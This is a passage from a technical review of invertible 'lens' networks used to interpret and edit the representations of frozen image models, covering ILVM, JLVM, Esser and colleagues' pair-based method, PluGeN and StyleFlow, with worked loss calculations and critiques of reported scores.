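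Even if the chain starts from z, exact recovery also requires that the flow use the same parameters for all inputs or that the user store each input's parameters. Adel and colleagues let the recognition network compute the parameters from z (and s). The map is invertible for any fixed parameters, but the overall map from z to z* may not be. For example, adding a number a to z is invertible for every fixed a, but if the network sets a = −z, every input ends up at 0.

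If the chain starts from z and its parameters are fixed, most of the machinery becomes unnecessary. Writing T(z) for the whole map and J for its Jacobian, the labelled objective is simply

log p(z, s) = log p*(T(z)) + log |det J(z)| + log p(s | T(z))

where p* is the prior on the lens coordinates. This is an equality. For an unlabelled point, the last term disappears. There is no decoder to train, no q₀ and no gap. Nielsen, Jaini and colleagues (2020), in *SurVAE Flows*, put both cases into one framework: an invertible map gives the exact likelihood, while a random map such as a VAE's gives a lower bound. They also show that the exact formula follows from the bound in the limit where the randomness shrinks to zero, so ILVM's two descriptions are closely related, though only one of them allows exact recovery.

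Adel and colleagues probably meant the invertible version. Their abstract describes a transformation of the input representation, and Adel's 2019 lecture slides mention "fully invertible transformations". It is unclear which version produced the experimental results. Esser and colleagues later avoided this ambiguity in their own lens by applying the map to z and maximising the exact likelihood.

### The interpretability score

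Higgins and colleagues had already proposed a way to score disentanglement, but it requires a simulator that can generate images with chosen factors. Adel and colleagues wanted a score that works on any test set with labels. For each attribute s_j, such as thickness, it takes two steps:

1. Find the coordinate z_i* with the highest mutual information with s_j.
2. Fit a linear probabilistic classifier that predicts s_j from that coordinate alone, and add up log p(s_j | z_i*) over the test points.

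The final score combines the results for all the attributes.

In practice, they sorted the values of each attribute into groups and used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Platt scaling then converts the distance from the boundary into a probability. They chose the hard-margin version of the support vector machine, which allows no errors on its training examples and so has no solution when the groups overlap. Ten digits spread along one coordinate would probably overlap somewhere, and the paper gives no procedure for that case.

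The units are also puzzling, because a sum of log-probabilities is zero or negative, yet the published scores are percentages. Suppose the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6 to the correct answers for four test images. The sum of the logarithms is −0.89. The average probability is 81%, the geometric mean is 80%, and the accuracy is 100%, because every correct answer has a probability above one half. Adel and colleagues don't explain which kind of percentage they report. Their scores can rank the methods within their paper, but comparing them with results from other papers would be risky.

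Other scores also relate single coordinates to single factors, but they penalise different faults. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes the SAP score, which trains a predictor for every pair of factor and coordinate, then takes the gap between the two best coordinates for each factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) uses mutual information instead of predictors. If two coordinates both track thickness perfectly, the gap is zero and so is the score for that factor, whereas ILVM's score ignores the second coordinate and is still the maximum.

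ILVM's score also does not penalise a coordinate that mixes factors. If the thick digits in a test set are mostly eights, one coordinate could score well for both thickness and digit identity. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) distinguishes this fault from spreading one factor over several coordinates. MIG and SAP penalise spreading, while another measure, DCI Disentanglement, penalises mixing. ILVM's score penalises neither, so a high value shows only that each label is easy to read from some coordinate.

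It can also overstate how easy factors are to read. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) warns that scores based on trained predictors can overfit when there are few samples.

### Joint training with an information bottleneck

The jointly learnt variable model (JLVM) has no frozen network. It trains an encoder, a decoder and a readout together on the images, and its objective comes from the information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999:

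I(z*; s) − β I(z*; x)

The first term increases with the information z* holds about the labels. The second subtracts β times the information z* holds about the image. Suppose z* holds one bit about thickness and five bits about the image in total. With β = 0.1, the objective is 0.5. If z* loses two bits unrelated to thickness, the objective rises to 0.7.

Computing these quantities directly is usually infeasible, so Adel and colleagues bound them. The information about the labels is at least E[log q(s | z*)] + H(s), and the data fix H(s), so it is enough to train a readout that predicts the labels well. The information about the image is at most the average of KL(p(z* | x) ‖ q(z*)), which measures how much the distribution of z* for one image differs from a common reference distribution q(z*). They then add the usual VAE objective, because z* still has to reconstruct the image:

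E[log p(x | z*)] − KL(q(z* | x) ‖ p(z*)) − β KL(p(z* | x) ‖ q(z*)) + E[log q(s | z*)]

The two KL terms have nearly the same form, and Adel and colleagues conclude that compressing the image amounts to extra regularisation. JLVM closely resembles β-VAE. If the encoder matched the true distribution of z* given x, and both KL terms used the same reference distribution, they would add up to (1 + β) times the ordinary VAE penalty. JLVM would then be a β-VAE with a linear label readout, and would share β-VAE's main difficulty, a penalty that removes information needed for reconstruction. Adel and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may conflict and choose β by cross-validation.

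Alemi and Fischer (2016) bounded the same trade-off two years earlier in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* and described it in nearly the same words. Adel and colleagues don't cite that work. JLVM adds the requirement to reconstruct the image and the restriction to a simple readout.

To compute JLVM's second KL term exactly, Adel and colleagues assume that p(z* | x) is Gaussian because the prior and the likelihood are. This follows when the decoder is linear, but generally not when a neural network computes the likelihood's mean.

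The other assumption is about how the variables depend on each other. JLVM assumes that the labels generate z* and z* generates the image, so the image is related to the labels only through z*. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that the original bottleneck instead assumes that z* is related to the labels only through the image. JLVM's encoder is also consistent with this second assumption, because it reads only the image. If both assumptions hold exactly, z* must contain all the information that the image has about the labels, but penalizing the information z* contains about the image does not guarantee this.

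### What the experiments found

Adel and colleagues tested both models on three image collections. The attributes were digit identity and stroke thickness for MNIST, lighting and colour saturation for Street View house numbers (SVHN), and viewing angle and width for 3D chairs. They compared both models with InfoGAN, the GAN that learns its codes from a mutual information reward.

| Interpretability score (%) | ILVM | JLVM | InfoGAN |
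|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.2 ± 1.3 | 89.8 ± 0.9 | 83.3 ± 1.8 |
| SVHN | 85.7 ± 0.9 | 90.1 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 1.3 |
| 3D chairs | 87.4 ± 1.0 | 89.8 ± 1.5 | 85.2 ± 1.4 |

The lens does better than joint training by 5.4 points on MNIST, but worse by 4.4 and 2.4 points on the other two datasets. Adel and colleagues suggest that JLVM does better when the data contain few variations of each object. This explanation fits SVHN, which consists of photographs of different houses. It fits the chairs dataset less well, because that shows each of 1,393 chairs from 62 viewpoints, and viewing angle was one of the two attributes.

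The paper's other explanation is more convincing. A lens can use only the information the VAE kept in z, and this VAE may have represented lighting poorly. Measuring how well an unrestricted predictor could recover each attribute from z would have tested this directly, but the paper reports no such test.

JLVM's gains in interpretability came with a worse fit to the data. In the test log-likelihoods given earlier, the gap between JLVM and ILVM is much larger on SVHN and the chairs, where JLVM had the better interpretability score, than on MNIST, where ILVM did. This is consistent with joint training trading fit for interpretability, although three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

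These likelihoods don't test the claim that the lens itself loses nothing. The natural test is to compare ILVM with the VAE without a lens, since their likelihoods should be identical if the lens is exactly invertible, but the paper gives no figure for that VAE. ILVM's −110.4 on MNIST is also weak next to the values between about −90 and −85 that Rezende and Mohamed reported in 2015. The gap may come from the preprocessing, because Rezende and Mohamed converted every pixel to black or white, and Adel and colleagues don't state whether they did the same.

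#### The comparison with InfoGAN

ILVM's lead over InfoGAN ranges from 1.8 points on SVHN to 11.9 on MNIST. This lead is hard to interpret because ILVM received labels for the tested attributes, while InfoGAN, which Chen and colleagues describe as needing "no supervision of any kind", received none. In their MNIST experiments, InfoGAN's continuous codes controlled rotation and width. Thickness had no code of its own, and the generator adjusted it along with rotation and width to keep the digits looking natural. If the InfoGAN in this comparison learned similar codes, part of its score reflects thickness, an attribute it was not trained to represent.

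The score also favours ILVM, which is trained to maximise log p(s | z*) for a linear readout on the labelled points and then scored on log p(s | z*) for a linear classifier on the test points. It is reasonable to check whether a model has learned its training objective, and right to use new examples to do so, but this gives little evidence about whether people find the representation easier to understand than one trained with a different goal.

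Adel and colleagues add that they treated InfoGAN's style variables as the side information. This could mean that the style variables replaced either z* or the human labels. If they replaced the labels, InfoGAN's scores would measure how well its representation predicts its own style variables, while the other two models' scores measure how well their representations predict human labels.

β-VAE has no score at all. Adel and colleagues say that their score does not apply to it, because computing the joint likelihood of the latent space and the factors is infeasible. Yet the two steps need only a code for each test image and a label, and β-VAE's encoder provides the code. A score for the untouched VAE representation would have been even more useful. If the best single coordinate of z already scored 90% on MNIST, the lens would have added about five points, and if it scored 40%, the lens would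 have done most of the work.

The paper also doesn't give the number of labels behind these scores, mentioning only limited side information and "a few" of the MNIST images. In the work of Kingma and colleagues, nearest neighbours' error fell from 25.81% with 100 labels to 6.04% with 3,000, so ILVM's 95.2% would be impressive with 50 labels but unremarkable with 5,000. In a separate experiment, the model chose which points a person should label, 50 at a time, but we can't tell from that how many labels went into the main comparison.

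#### Editing images

The images are more direct evidence that the coordinates do what their labels suggest. On MNIST, Adel and colleagues held the coordinate most informative about thickness fixed and varied the one most informative about digit identity. In the examples shown, ILVM produced all ten digits with roughly the same stroke thickness. JLVM also produced all ten, but the thickness varied more. The digits did not appear in numerical order along the coordinate, and the paper shows them rearranged.

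On SVHN and the chairs, they compared the two models with InfoGAN and β-VAE by varying one coordinate at a time. JLVM produced the widest range of lighting conditions and viewing angles, followed by ILVM. The score table shows the same order but omits β-VAE. However, they selected the examples and judged them by eye, and a wide range of lighting doesn't rule out other properties changing at the same time.

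They also fitted two-dimensional versions to a small medical dataset with three diagnoses: healthy, myopathic and neurogenic. Both models separated the three groups better than a plain VAE did, and JLVM separated the healthy and myopathic cases most clearly. Both models used the diagnoses as side information during training, so some separation is expected.

#### A hidden layer of a classifier

All the results so far concern generative models. For a discriminative network, z is the output of a hidden layer instead of a draw from a VAE's encoder, and the bounds stay the same. Adel and colleagues tried this on a network trained on rotated MNIST digits, with the angle of rotation as side information.

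They plotted the hidden layer's values for three images, two of which had a similar orientation. They saw hardly any resemblance between the plots for those two before applying the lens, and some similarities afterwards. They call the result preliminary, and it gives only weak support to the "discriminative" half of the paper's title, because it covers three images, with no score and no measure of how often the pattern holds. They also didn't test whether changing the orientation coordinate and mapping the result back to the hidden layer would alter the classifier's output. The plots suggest that the layer contained information about orientation, but they don't show whether the classifier used it to recognise digits.

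## Learning from image pairs and sketches

ILVM learns each factor from labels and usually gives it a single coordinate. A single coordinate suits stroke thickness better than animal species, which have no natural order. The invertible interpretation network, a lens from Esser and colleagues, instead learns each factor from pairs of images that share it and gives the factor a group of coordinates.

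### Named factors and a residual

The N lens coordinates are divided into K + 1 groups. Groups 1 to K represent the named factors, and group 0 represents the residual factor. For coloured handwritten digits, group 1 could represent digit identity and group 2 colour, while group 0 would represent everything else, such as slant and stroke thickness.

Under the prior, the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Esser and colleagues chose this prior so that a user can change one factor without affecting the others, draw new values for it at random, and move smoothly between two of its values. The image pairs, rather than the prior, determine which group of coordinates holds the digit.

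### The loss for a pair

Suppose two images share factor F, like a red seven and a green seven. Write z_a and z_b for their representations, a and b for their lens coordinates, and a_F and b_F for the coordinates in group F. The first image follows the prior. The second depends on the first only through group F:

b_F ~ N(σa_F, 1 − σ²)

b_k ~ N(0, 1) for every other group k

Here σ is a correlation between 0 and 1. Esser and colleagues set it to 0.9, keeping it below 1 to allow for poorly matched pairs. The first image contributes σ² to the variance of b_F, and fresh noise contributes 1 − σ². These add up to 1, so the second image also follows the prior when considered alone.

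The change-of-variables rule gives the likelihood of the two representations:

p(z_a, z_b | F) = p(a) |det J(z_a)| · p(b | a, F) |det J(z_b)|

For a Gaussian, the negative log-density is the squared distance from the mean divided by twice the variance, plus a constant. Taking the negative logarithm of the product and dropping the constants gives the loss for one pair:

½‖a‖² − log |det J(z_a)| + ½ Σ_{k≠F} ‖b_k‖² + ‖b_F − σa_F‖² / (2(1 − σ²)) − log |det J(z_b)|

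The published formula omits the factors of ½. Minimising it as printed would give the lens coordinates a variance of ½ instead of 1. The omission is probably a misprint, because Esser and colleagues include the ½ in their code.

The squared lengths ‖a‖² and ‖b_k‖² pull points towards zero, the determinant terms counter this, and the two balance at a variance of 1.

The term with σ pulls the second image towards the first, but only in group F. Suppose a coordinate of a_F is 1.5. If the matching coordinate of b_F is 1.35, it adds nothing to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 1.9, and at −1.5 it adds 21.4. In any other group, a coordinate of −1.5 in the second image adds 1.1, whatever the first image's value.

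This raises the loss when group F holds the wrong information. A coordinate in the group adds 0.5 to the loss on average if it follows something the two images share, with a correlation of 0.9, but about 4.8 if it follows something unrelated, such as colour in a pair of sevens. Training therefore fills the digit group with whatever same-digit pairs have in common.

The prior has to keep the digit out of the residual. The pair term doesn't do this directly, since each residual coordinate adds 0.5 to it on average whether or not the two images agree on that coordinate. If the digit group already determines the digit, a residual that also contained information about the digit would depend on the digit group, and the independent Gaussians would fit worse. But if the digit group has too few coordinates, some information about the digit can remain in the residual.

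In the main experiments, the pairs came from existing labels, so the results don't show how few comparisons a person would need to make. In the code that Esser and colleagues released, half of the coloured-digit pairs show the same digit in different random colours, and the other half show randomly chosen digits in the same colour. For celebrity faces, the code picks an attribute such as glasses and then a second face with the same label for that attribute.

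### How many coordinates each factor gets

Because the lens is invertible, every coordinate given to one factor is unavailable to the others. Esser and colleagues divide them up by measuring how much of each factor the frozen network has kept. If two images share a factor and the network represents it, their representations should be correlated. The score for factor F is the sum of these correlations over all the coordinates of z:

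s_F = Σ_i corr(z_a,i, z_b,i)

The method uses correlation in place of mutual information, assuming for simplicity that the paired values are jointly Gaussian. The residual gets the maximum score, N, and each factor then receives a share of the N coordinates in proportion to exp(s_F), rounded down.

They applied this to an autoencoder and a digit classifier, both trained on MNIST digits in random colours and both with 64-number representations:

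| Coordinates out of 64 | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The pattern makes sense. An autoencoder has to reproduce the colour, while a digit classifier can ignore it.

The printed rule can't have produced these numbers, though. Even a factor with an average correlation of 0.9 would score 57.6 against the residual's 64, and after the exponential and rounding it would get no coordinates. The released code divides the summed covariance by the total variance, which keeps scores at or below about 1, and gives the residual a score of 1. With this version, Esser and colleagues report the same split for their released classifier and a slightly different one for the autoencoder, which gets 13 coordinates for the digit and 17 for colour.

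Under the code's rule, a digit score of 0.67 and a colour score of zero give exactly 22 digit coordinates and 11 colour coordinates. The classifier's 11 colour coordinates are therefore about what colour would get if the measure had detected no colour information in the representation. The comparison between the two networks is informative, but the number of coordinates does not directly measure how much a network stores.

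### Pairs from two sketches

For unlabelled factors, Esser and colleagues generate the image pairs from two sketches, such as a round one and an angular one. They use a style-transfer network, trained on animal photographs and paintings, to redraw each image in the style of each sketch. The two redrawn versions form a pair, and the original also forms a pair with each of them.

These pairs show a change in a factor rather than a shared factor, so the model reverses the groups' roles. The two images are independent in group F and correlated in every other group. The rest of the loss stays the same.

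The method assumes that the style transfer changes only roundness. Two drawings can also differ in line density, darkness or texture, and a style-transfer network may copy any of these. The factor labelled "roundness" would then include those differences too. The method also assumes that the frozen network processes redrawn images much as it processes photographs. Esser and colleagues write that "two sketches are worth a thousand labels", but they didn't compare a lens trained on sketches with one trained on labels for the same factor.

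### Swapping factors between images

If the lens has separated two factors, a user should be able to combine one factor from one image with the other factor from a second image and get a sensible result. Esser and colleagues tested this with autoencoders. They converted two images to lens coordinates, replaced one group of coordinates in the first with the same group from the second, mapped the result back to the autoencoder's representation and decoded it.

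With animal faces, they combined the species group of one image with the residual of another. The decoded animals had the species of the first image and the gaze direction of the second. With fashion photographs, they transferred clothing and appearance between people in different positions without changing the pose. With coloured digits, they swapped digit, colour and residual separately.

These swaps are a harder test than ILVM's one-coordinate edits, because a swap replaces a whole group and the images needn't be aligned. But the evidence is again a set of selected pictures, and the paper doesn't report how often a swapped face had the right species or kept its gaze.

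### How a classifier responds

A classifier has no decoder to turn an edited representation into an image. Esser and colleagues therefore changed one group of lens coordinates, mapped the result back to the hidden layer, and ran the remaining layers to see whether the predicted class changed. They made the changes with a random walk that keeps pulling the values back towards the centre of the Gaussian, so the edited points stay in a plausible range.

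The first test used the coloured-digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate. Walks in the digit group changed the predicted class and moved the representation from one cluster of digits to another. Walks in the colour group hardly affected the prediction, and the representation mostly stayed in its original cluster. This was expected, because colour and digit are unrelated in these data and a classifier that depended on colour could not be so accurate. So the experiment is mainly a check that the lens works.

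Esser and colleagues fitted a lens to a ResNet-50 that classified animal faces, with groups of variables for greyness, roundness and a residual. Changing greyness had little effect on the predicted class, but changing roundness often altered it. They conclude that the classifier relies to some degree on contour shape.

In the roundness result, the classifier could be responding to texture instead of contours. If the factor came from the sketch pairs, it includes anything else the style transfer changed, and style transfer changes texture. Even a clear response doesn't show whether the classifier uses the factor on unedited images.

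### Sampling without labels, and the beard problem

The lens can also learn without pairs, by maximising the likelihood of z alone. The lens coordinates then follow a standard Gaussian, so a user can generate images with an ordinary autoencoder by drawing a random point from that Gaussian, mapping it back to z and decoding it.

To measure image quality, Esser and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They compared their scores with published results for five earlier models, four of them GANs:

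| FID (lower is better) | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens on an autoencoder | 6.4 | 16.0 | 45.7 | 20.2 |
| Best of the five earlier models | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 30.3 |

FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CelebA contains celebrity faces. The lens did better on all four datasets, but part of the improvement comes from the autoencoder, which Esser and colleagues trained with a discriminator like a GAN's. In their later code release, they changed that discriminator and reported an FID of 9.7 on FashionMNIST. Neither result measures interpretability, because a model can produce good samples even if none of its coordinates corresponds to a nameable factor.

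To edit an attribute after this kind of training, a user can subtract the average lens coordinates of faces without the attribute from the average for faces with it, and use the result as a direction. Esser and colleagues did this for beards. In three of the four faces they show, adding a beard also changed the person's apparent gender. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs. The average bearded face in CelebA also differs from the average beardless face in other features associated with being male, so the direction includes those features too.

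Naming both factors doesn't remove the difficulty. When Esser and colleagues trained a lens with named factors on the same photographs, a plot of gender against beard had an empty corner where women with beards would have been. The prior assumes that the two factors are independent, but independent coordinates can't match labels that depend on each other. The lens has to fit the prior less well or let each group of coordinates carry some of the other factor.

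### Recovering what a network discards

A lens can't restore information that the classifier discarded. If a face-recognition network discards pose, photographs that differ only in pose produce nearly the same z, and a decoder can't recover the original photograph from z alone. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer added a step that fills in the missing information.

They first trained an autoencoder whose code, y, keeps enough information to reconstruct the image. They then trained an invertible network t that converts y to a vector v of the same length, with z as an extra input to its coupling layers:

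v = t(y | z)

y = t⁻¹(v | z)

The loss is ½‖v‖² − log |det ∂v/∂y|, the usual Gaussian negative log-likelihood. It encourages v to have the same standard Gaussian distribution whatever z is, so ideally v contains no information about z. Since z and v together must determine y, v has to contain the information about y that z lacks. The team calls v the invariances of the representation. For example, if z records who a person is but not which way they are facing, v describes the pose.

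To see what z contains, a user keeps z fixed, draws several random values of v, computes y for each and decodes the results. z contains only the properties that stay the same across the images. A second invertible network, trained with the pair loss described above, then translates y into named factors. The code y has 128 numbers in most of the experiments, so both networks stay small even when z is large.

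If z determined part of y exactly, t could increase the likelihood without limit by stretching that part. The team avoided this by using an autoencoder that adds random noise to its code.

#### Pictures from deep layers

Earlier methods trained a decoder to produce one image directly from z. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, the new method's sampled images had an FID of 23.6 at the last convolutional layer, compared with 25.2 for images from such a decoder. At the output, where the network has discarded most of the image, the FIDs were 27.4 and 352.6. The direct decoder produces artefacts because it has to produce a single image when thousands are possible, whereas the new method samples one plausible image at a time.

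However, a realistic picture may not accurately show what z stores. The autoencoder and t fill in whatever usually accompanies z in the training data, so a property can stay constant either because z stores it or because z stores something correlated with it.

#### Glasses and digits

For FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the team generated 250 images for each of 100 photographs at several depths. The variation among the images grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in deeper layers, which is desirable in a system that identifies people, but glasses remained visible in samples from every layer. The team then edited named factors in photographs and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. Gender and glasses had the largest effects. The team infers that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put on glasses, though they tested this on edited images, not on photographs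 of the same person with and without glasses.

They also followed a small classifier, SqueezeNet, as it learned to recognise digits with random foreground and background colours. For 20 checkpoints, they measured how much of the variance in each named factor z explained:

| Variance explained by z | After 4,000 steps | After 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

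Before training, z mostly contained background colour, which is easy to read from the pixels. The main change came between 10,000 and 15,000 steps. The result shows that SqueezeNet discarded colour before its final layer. Accuracy alone can't show this, because the network could have kept the colour and ignored it in that layer. The trend is easier to interpret than the percentages. At 36,000 steps, images sampled from the same z already showed the same digit, even though z explained only about a third of the digit factor's variance.

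#### Attacks and textures

An adversarial attack changes an image so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough to change the classifier's answer. The team altered a photograph that ResNet-101 had correctly classified as a Siamese cat so that the network labelled it a mountain lion. They computed v from the original photograph, combined it with each layer's z from the attacked photograph, and decoded the result. The decoded images shifted gradually towards the attack's target from layer to layer. The effect was strongest in the layers with the most invariances.

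They used the same approach to compare two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and one on versions redrawn in various artistic styles. The ordinary network's representation produced recognisable pictures of the matching object when the input was a patch of texture, but not when the input kept the object's shape and lost its natural texture. The network trained on redrawn images represented shape instead, and could turn sketches into realistic pictures. This supports the earlier hypothesis that ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, and is a reason to doubt that the animal classifier's response to "roundness" depended only on contours.

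#### Beards again

The follow-up also edited celebrity faces with six named factors: hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smile. Its edited images had better FIDs than those from StarGAN, a network built for editing faces, on every factor. Changing gender also changed hair length, and changing the beard factor had no effect on the women's faces. The team suggests that the model had correctly learned that gender causes beards and not the reverse. A simpler explanation is that the training photographs contain hardly any bearded women, so the decoder never learned to generate one.

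### Diffusion models take over

Later researchers still sampled many images from one frozen representation, but mostly replaced the invertible network with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in small steps. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) applied this to networks trained without labels. Such training usually encourages a network to discard information about crops, colour shifts and similar alterations, and people often assumed that the resulting representations lacked this information. The samples showed that the main representation still contained it, while the output of the projector, a small extra network used during training, did not. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) interpreted its samples by the same rule as Rombach, Esser and Ommer. Its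 own encoder discarded fine detail and background, while an encoder called MSN lost even the pose and number of objects.

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, measured how faithful such pictures are. They conditioned a pretrained diffusion model on a classifier's last spatial feature map, which records features at each position in the image, then ran the classifier on the generated picture. The original top prediction was among the new top five 87% of the time for ResNet-50, and 94% and 95% for the newer ConvNeXt and SwinV2. When they first averaged the features over all positions, the figures fell to between 42% and 47%. The pictures are good approximations, but the method has no exact inverse and no separate vector for what the classifier discarded.

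One reason for the shift is that modern pretrained image features have so many dimensions that normalizing flows struggle to model them, according to *SRC-Flow* (2026), which compresses the features before fitting the flow. A lens that did this would lose the guarantee of exactly recovering the original features.

Later work has continued to use invertible networks, but on smaller codes. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) applied the same kind of map to a language autoencoder's sentence codes. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) still uses a flow in the latent space of a frozen image autoencoder, but a separate trainable encoder extracts the factors from the image and passes them to the flow as input. These factors guide the generation of the code, whereas in a lens they are part of the code itself.

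*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) is the recent paper most similar to the 2020 work. It combines a simple lens with a diffusion decoder. The lens rotates the representation of a frozen image model so that the first few coordinates follow labelled attributes as closely as possible. The remaining coordinates hold everything else, like a residual factor. The decoder also receives a noise code computed from the original image, which supplies the pose, layout and texture that the representation leaves out, much as v does. To edit an image, the method moves one coordinate to the end of its observed range and decodes with the same noise code.

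They tested the method on a problem much like the beard one, training a classifier to detect blond hair on faces where gender predicted the label 98% of the time. They then edited hair and gender separately. A second classifier, trained without this bias, identified the edits that changed only gender but still fooled the first. Retraining on those images removed about 36% of the remaining error on a balanced test set, compared with 23% for the strongest slower method, which they ran only once.

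The separation was still imperfect. The improvement fell from 33% to 21% in a matched run where a person judged each direction once, instead of the second classifier judging every image. Bender and colleagues attribute the drop to directions that were "less cleanly separated". On ImageNet, an edit meant to add railway tracks often recomposed the whole scene.

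## Labelled attributes in pretrained image and molecule generators

Image pairs and sketches help when there are no labels. For faces, an automatic service can label glasses, beards or age on thousands of images. Wołczyk and colleagues designed PluGeN, their lens for frozen generators, to learn from such labels. Like ILVM in most of its experiments, PluGeN gives each factor a single coordinate, but it applies the flow directly to z and maximises an exact likelihood.

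The main test of PluGeN used StyleGAN, a GAN that generates photorealistic faces. StyleGAN turns its noise vector into a second vector of 512 numbers, which controls the generator at 18 points. PluGeN works on this second vector, which is z here.

### Two Gaussians per attribute

Suppose each image has K labels, with y_i = 1 if attribute i is present and 0 if it is absent. The lens T turns the N numbers of z into K attribute coordinates c and N − K style coordinates s, with these target distributions:

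c_i ~ N(1, σ₁²) if y_i = 1

c_i ~ N(−1, σ₀²) if y_i = 0

s ~ N(0, I)

The loss for one image is the negative log-likelihood of its representation given its labels:

−log p(z | y) = −Σ_i log p(c_i | y_i) − log p(s) − log |det J(z)|

The StyleGAN experiments start with σ₁ at 0.4. For a face with glasses, a glasses coordinate of 1 then adds only a constant to the loss. Beyond that constant, a coordinate of 0 adds 3.1 and −1 adds 12.5. Training shrinks σ₁ by 0.1% per epoch, so after 1,000 epochs it is about 0.15 and a coordinate of −1 adds about 92. Wide Gaussians early in training let the flow rearrange the data freely, and narrowing them later separates faces with glasses from those without.

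Wołczyk and colleagues also adjust the widths for rare attributes, setting each to σ√(2p), where p is the share of images with that label value. Only 6.5% of CelebA faces have glasses, so an error of a given size adds about 14 times as much to the loss for a face with glasses as for one without. This gives the two groups equal total weight.

If both values are equally common, the log-odds that the attribute is present are 2c_i/σ². This is linear in the single coordinate c_i, so PluGeN fits Adel and colleagues' definition of interpretability even though it trains no separate readout. For a continuous label, scaled to between −1 and 1, the Gaussian is centred on the label's value.

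### Editing an image

1. Find z. An autoencoder's encoder computes it directly. For a GAN, the user searches by gradient descent for a code that reproduces the photograph.
2. Compute (c, s) = T(z).
3. Set the chosen c_i to 1 to add the attribute or −1 to remove it, and leave everything else alone.
4. Compute the edited representation, T⁻¹(c, s).
5. Run the frozen generator on it.

To create a new image instead, the user draws c from the Gaussians for the desired labels and s from the standard Gaussian, then carries out the last two steps.

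Values between −1 and 1 give intermediate results. CelebA labels eyes only as narrow or not, yet moving the narrow-eyes coordinate gradually closes them. Values far outside the range work less well. For example, a strongly negative value for "bangs" produced a white patch on the forehead.

### StyleFlow needs the labels first

*StyleFlow* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) had already used a flow to edit StyleGAN faces, but it gave the attributes to the flow as an extra input. In this continuous flow, a network computes a velocity for each point at each moment, and a numerical solver follows the resulting path. Solving backwards in time inverts the map.

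If a is the vector of attributes, an edit takes two passes:

v = T(z | a_old)

z_new = T⁻¹(v | a_new)

The leftover vector v ideally contains only what the extra input doesn't explain, as in the flow that Rombach, Esser and Ommer used to isolate what a classifier discards. No coordinate of v represents glasses, and a user can't read an attribute from v.

The method therefore needs the values of all the original image's attributes before it can change any of them. Abdal and colleagues described each face with 17 numbers. Eight came from Microsoft's Face API, an automatic labelling service, and the other nine, which describe the lighting, came from another network. The team trained the flow on 10,000 generated faces labelled this way.

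A wrong label spoils the edit. Suppose z is a single number and the flow is z = v + 3a, with a = 1 for glasses and a = 0 for none. A face without glasses at z = 2 has v = 2, and adding glasses moves it to 5. If the classifier wrongly labels this face as having glasses, v comes out as −1. Requesting glasses then leaves the face at 2, still without them, and requesting no glasses moves it to −1, although it needed no change. *Normalizing flow models for modeling uncertainty in machine learning tasks* (Wielopolski, 2024) includes a longer version of the PluGeN paper with a two-dimensional test of this problem. Points mapped through the flow with a wrong label and mapped back with the right one tended to land outside the data.

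In principle, a conditional flow can infer labels itself by computing the likelihood of z under every combination of labels. That takes 256 passes for eight binary attributes and about a trillion for CelebA's 40.

Abdal and colleagues also found that a flow trained on one attribute at a time changed other attributes during edits, and that training on all the attributes together reduced these unintended changes. They insert the edited vector at only some of StyleGAN's 18 input points. For example, they use two for facial expression.

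### Accuracy and image quality on StyleGAN

Wołczyk and colleagues changed five attributes in both directions and used the Face API to check whether each edit had worked. PluGeN succeeded 90% of the time and StyleFlow 86%. Most of the gap comes from adding glasses, which worked 90% of the time with PluGeN and 70% with StyleFlow. Making people bald worked only about half the time with either model. PluGeN also edited about 100 times faster. Since the Face API had also labelled the training images, the success rates measure agreement with the API, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

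StyleFlow's images had a better FID than PluGeN's (32.59 against 46.51, where lower is better). Wołczyk and colleagues point out that a model's FID gets worse when it produces combinations of attributes that are rare in the real photographs. A model that makes a woman's face more masculine when it adds a beard would therefore score better than one that leaves the rest of her face unchanged.

This can explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, because both models received the same requests and their success rates differ by only four points. The longer version repeats the comparison and reports the same average accuracies, with FIDs of 25.95 for PluGeN and 18.55 for StyleFlow. It now says only that rare combinations "partially" explain the difference. Measuring FID separately on common combinations would have shown how much of the gap comes from rare ones.

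The longer version also measured how far each edit moved the face in the feature space of ArcFace, a face-recognition network. The average squared distance was 0.36 for PluGeN and 0.53 for StyleFlow, which suggests that PluGeN preserved identity better. However, *Face Identity-Aware Disentanglement in StyleGAN* (Suwała, Wójcik and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlaps with PluGeN's, found much less difference on real photographs. That team changed each attribute only as far as needed to change a classifier's prediction, and the distances were 0.31 and 0.33. Some of PluGeN's earlier advantage may therefore have come from making smaller edits.

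#### A linear baseline

InterFaceGAN edits an attribute by moving the latent code along a straight line. The longer version compares it with PluGeN on PGGAN, an older face generator:

| Edit accuracy | PluGeN | InterFaceGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Glasses | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.99 | 0.77 |
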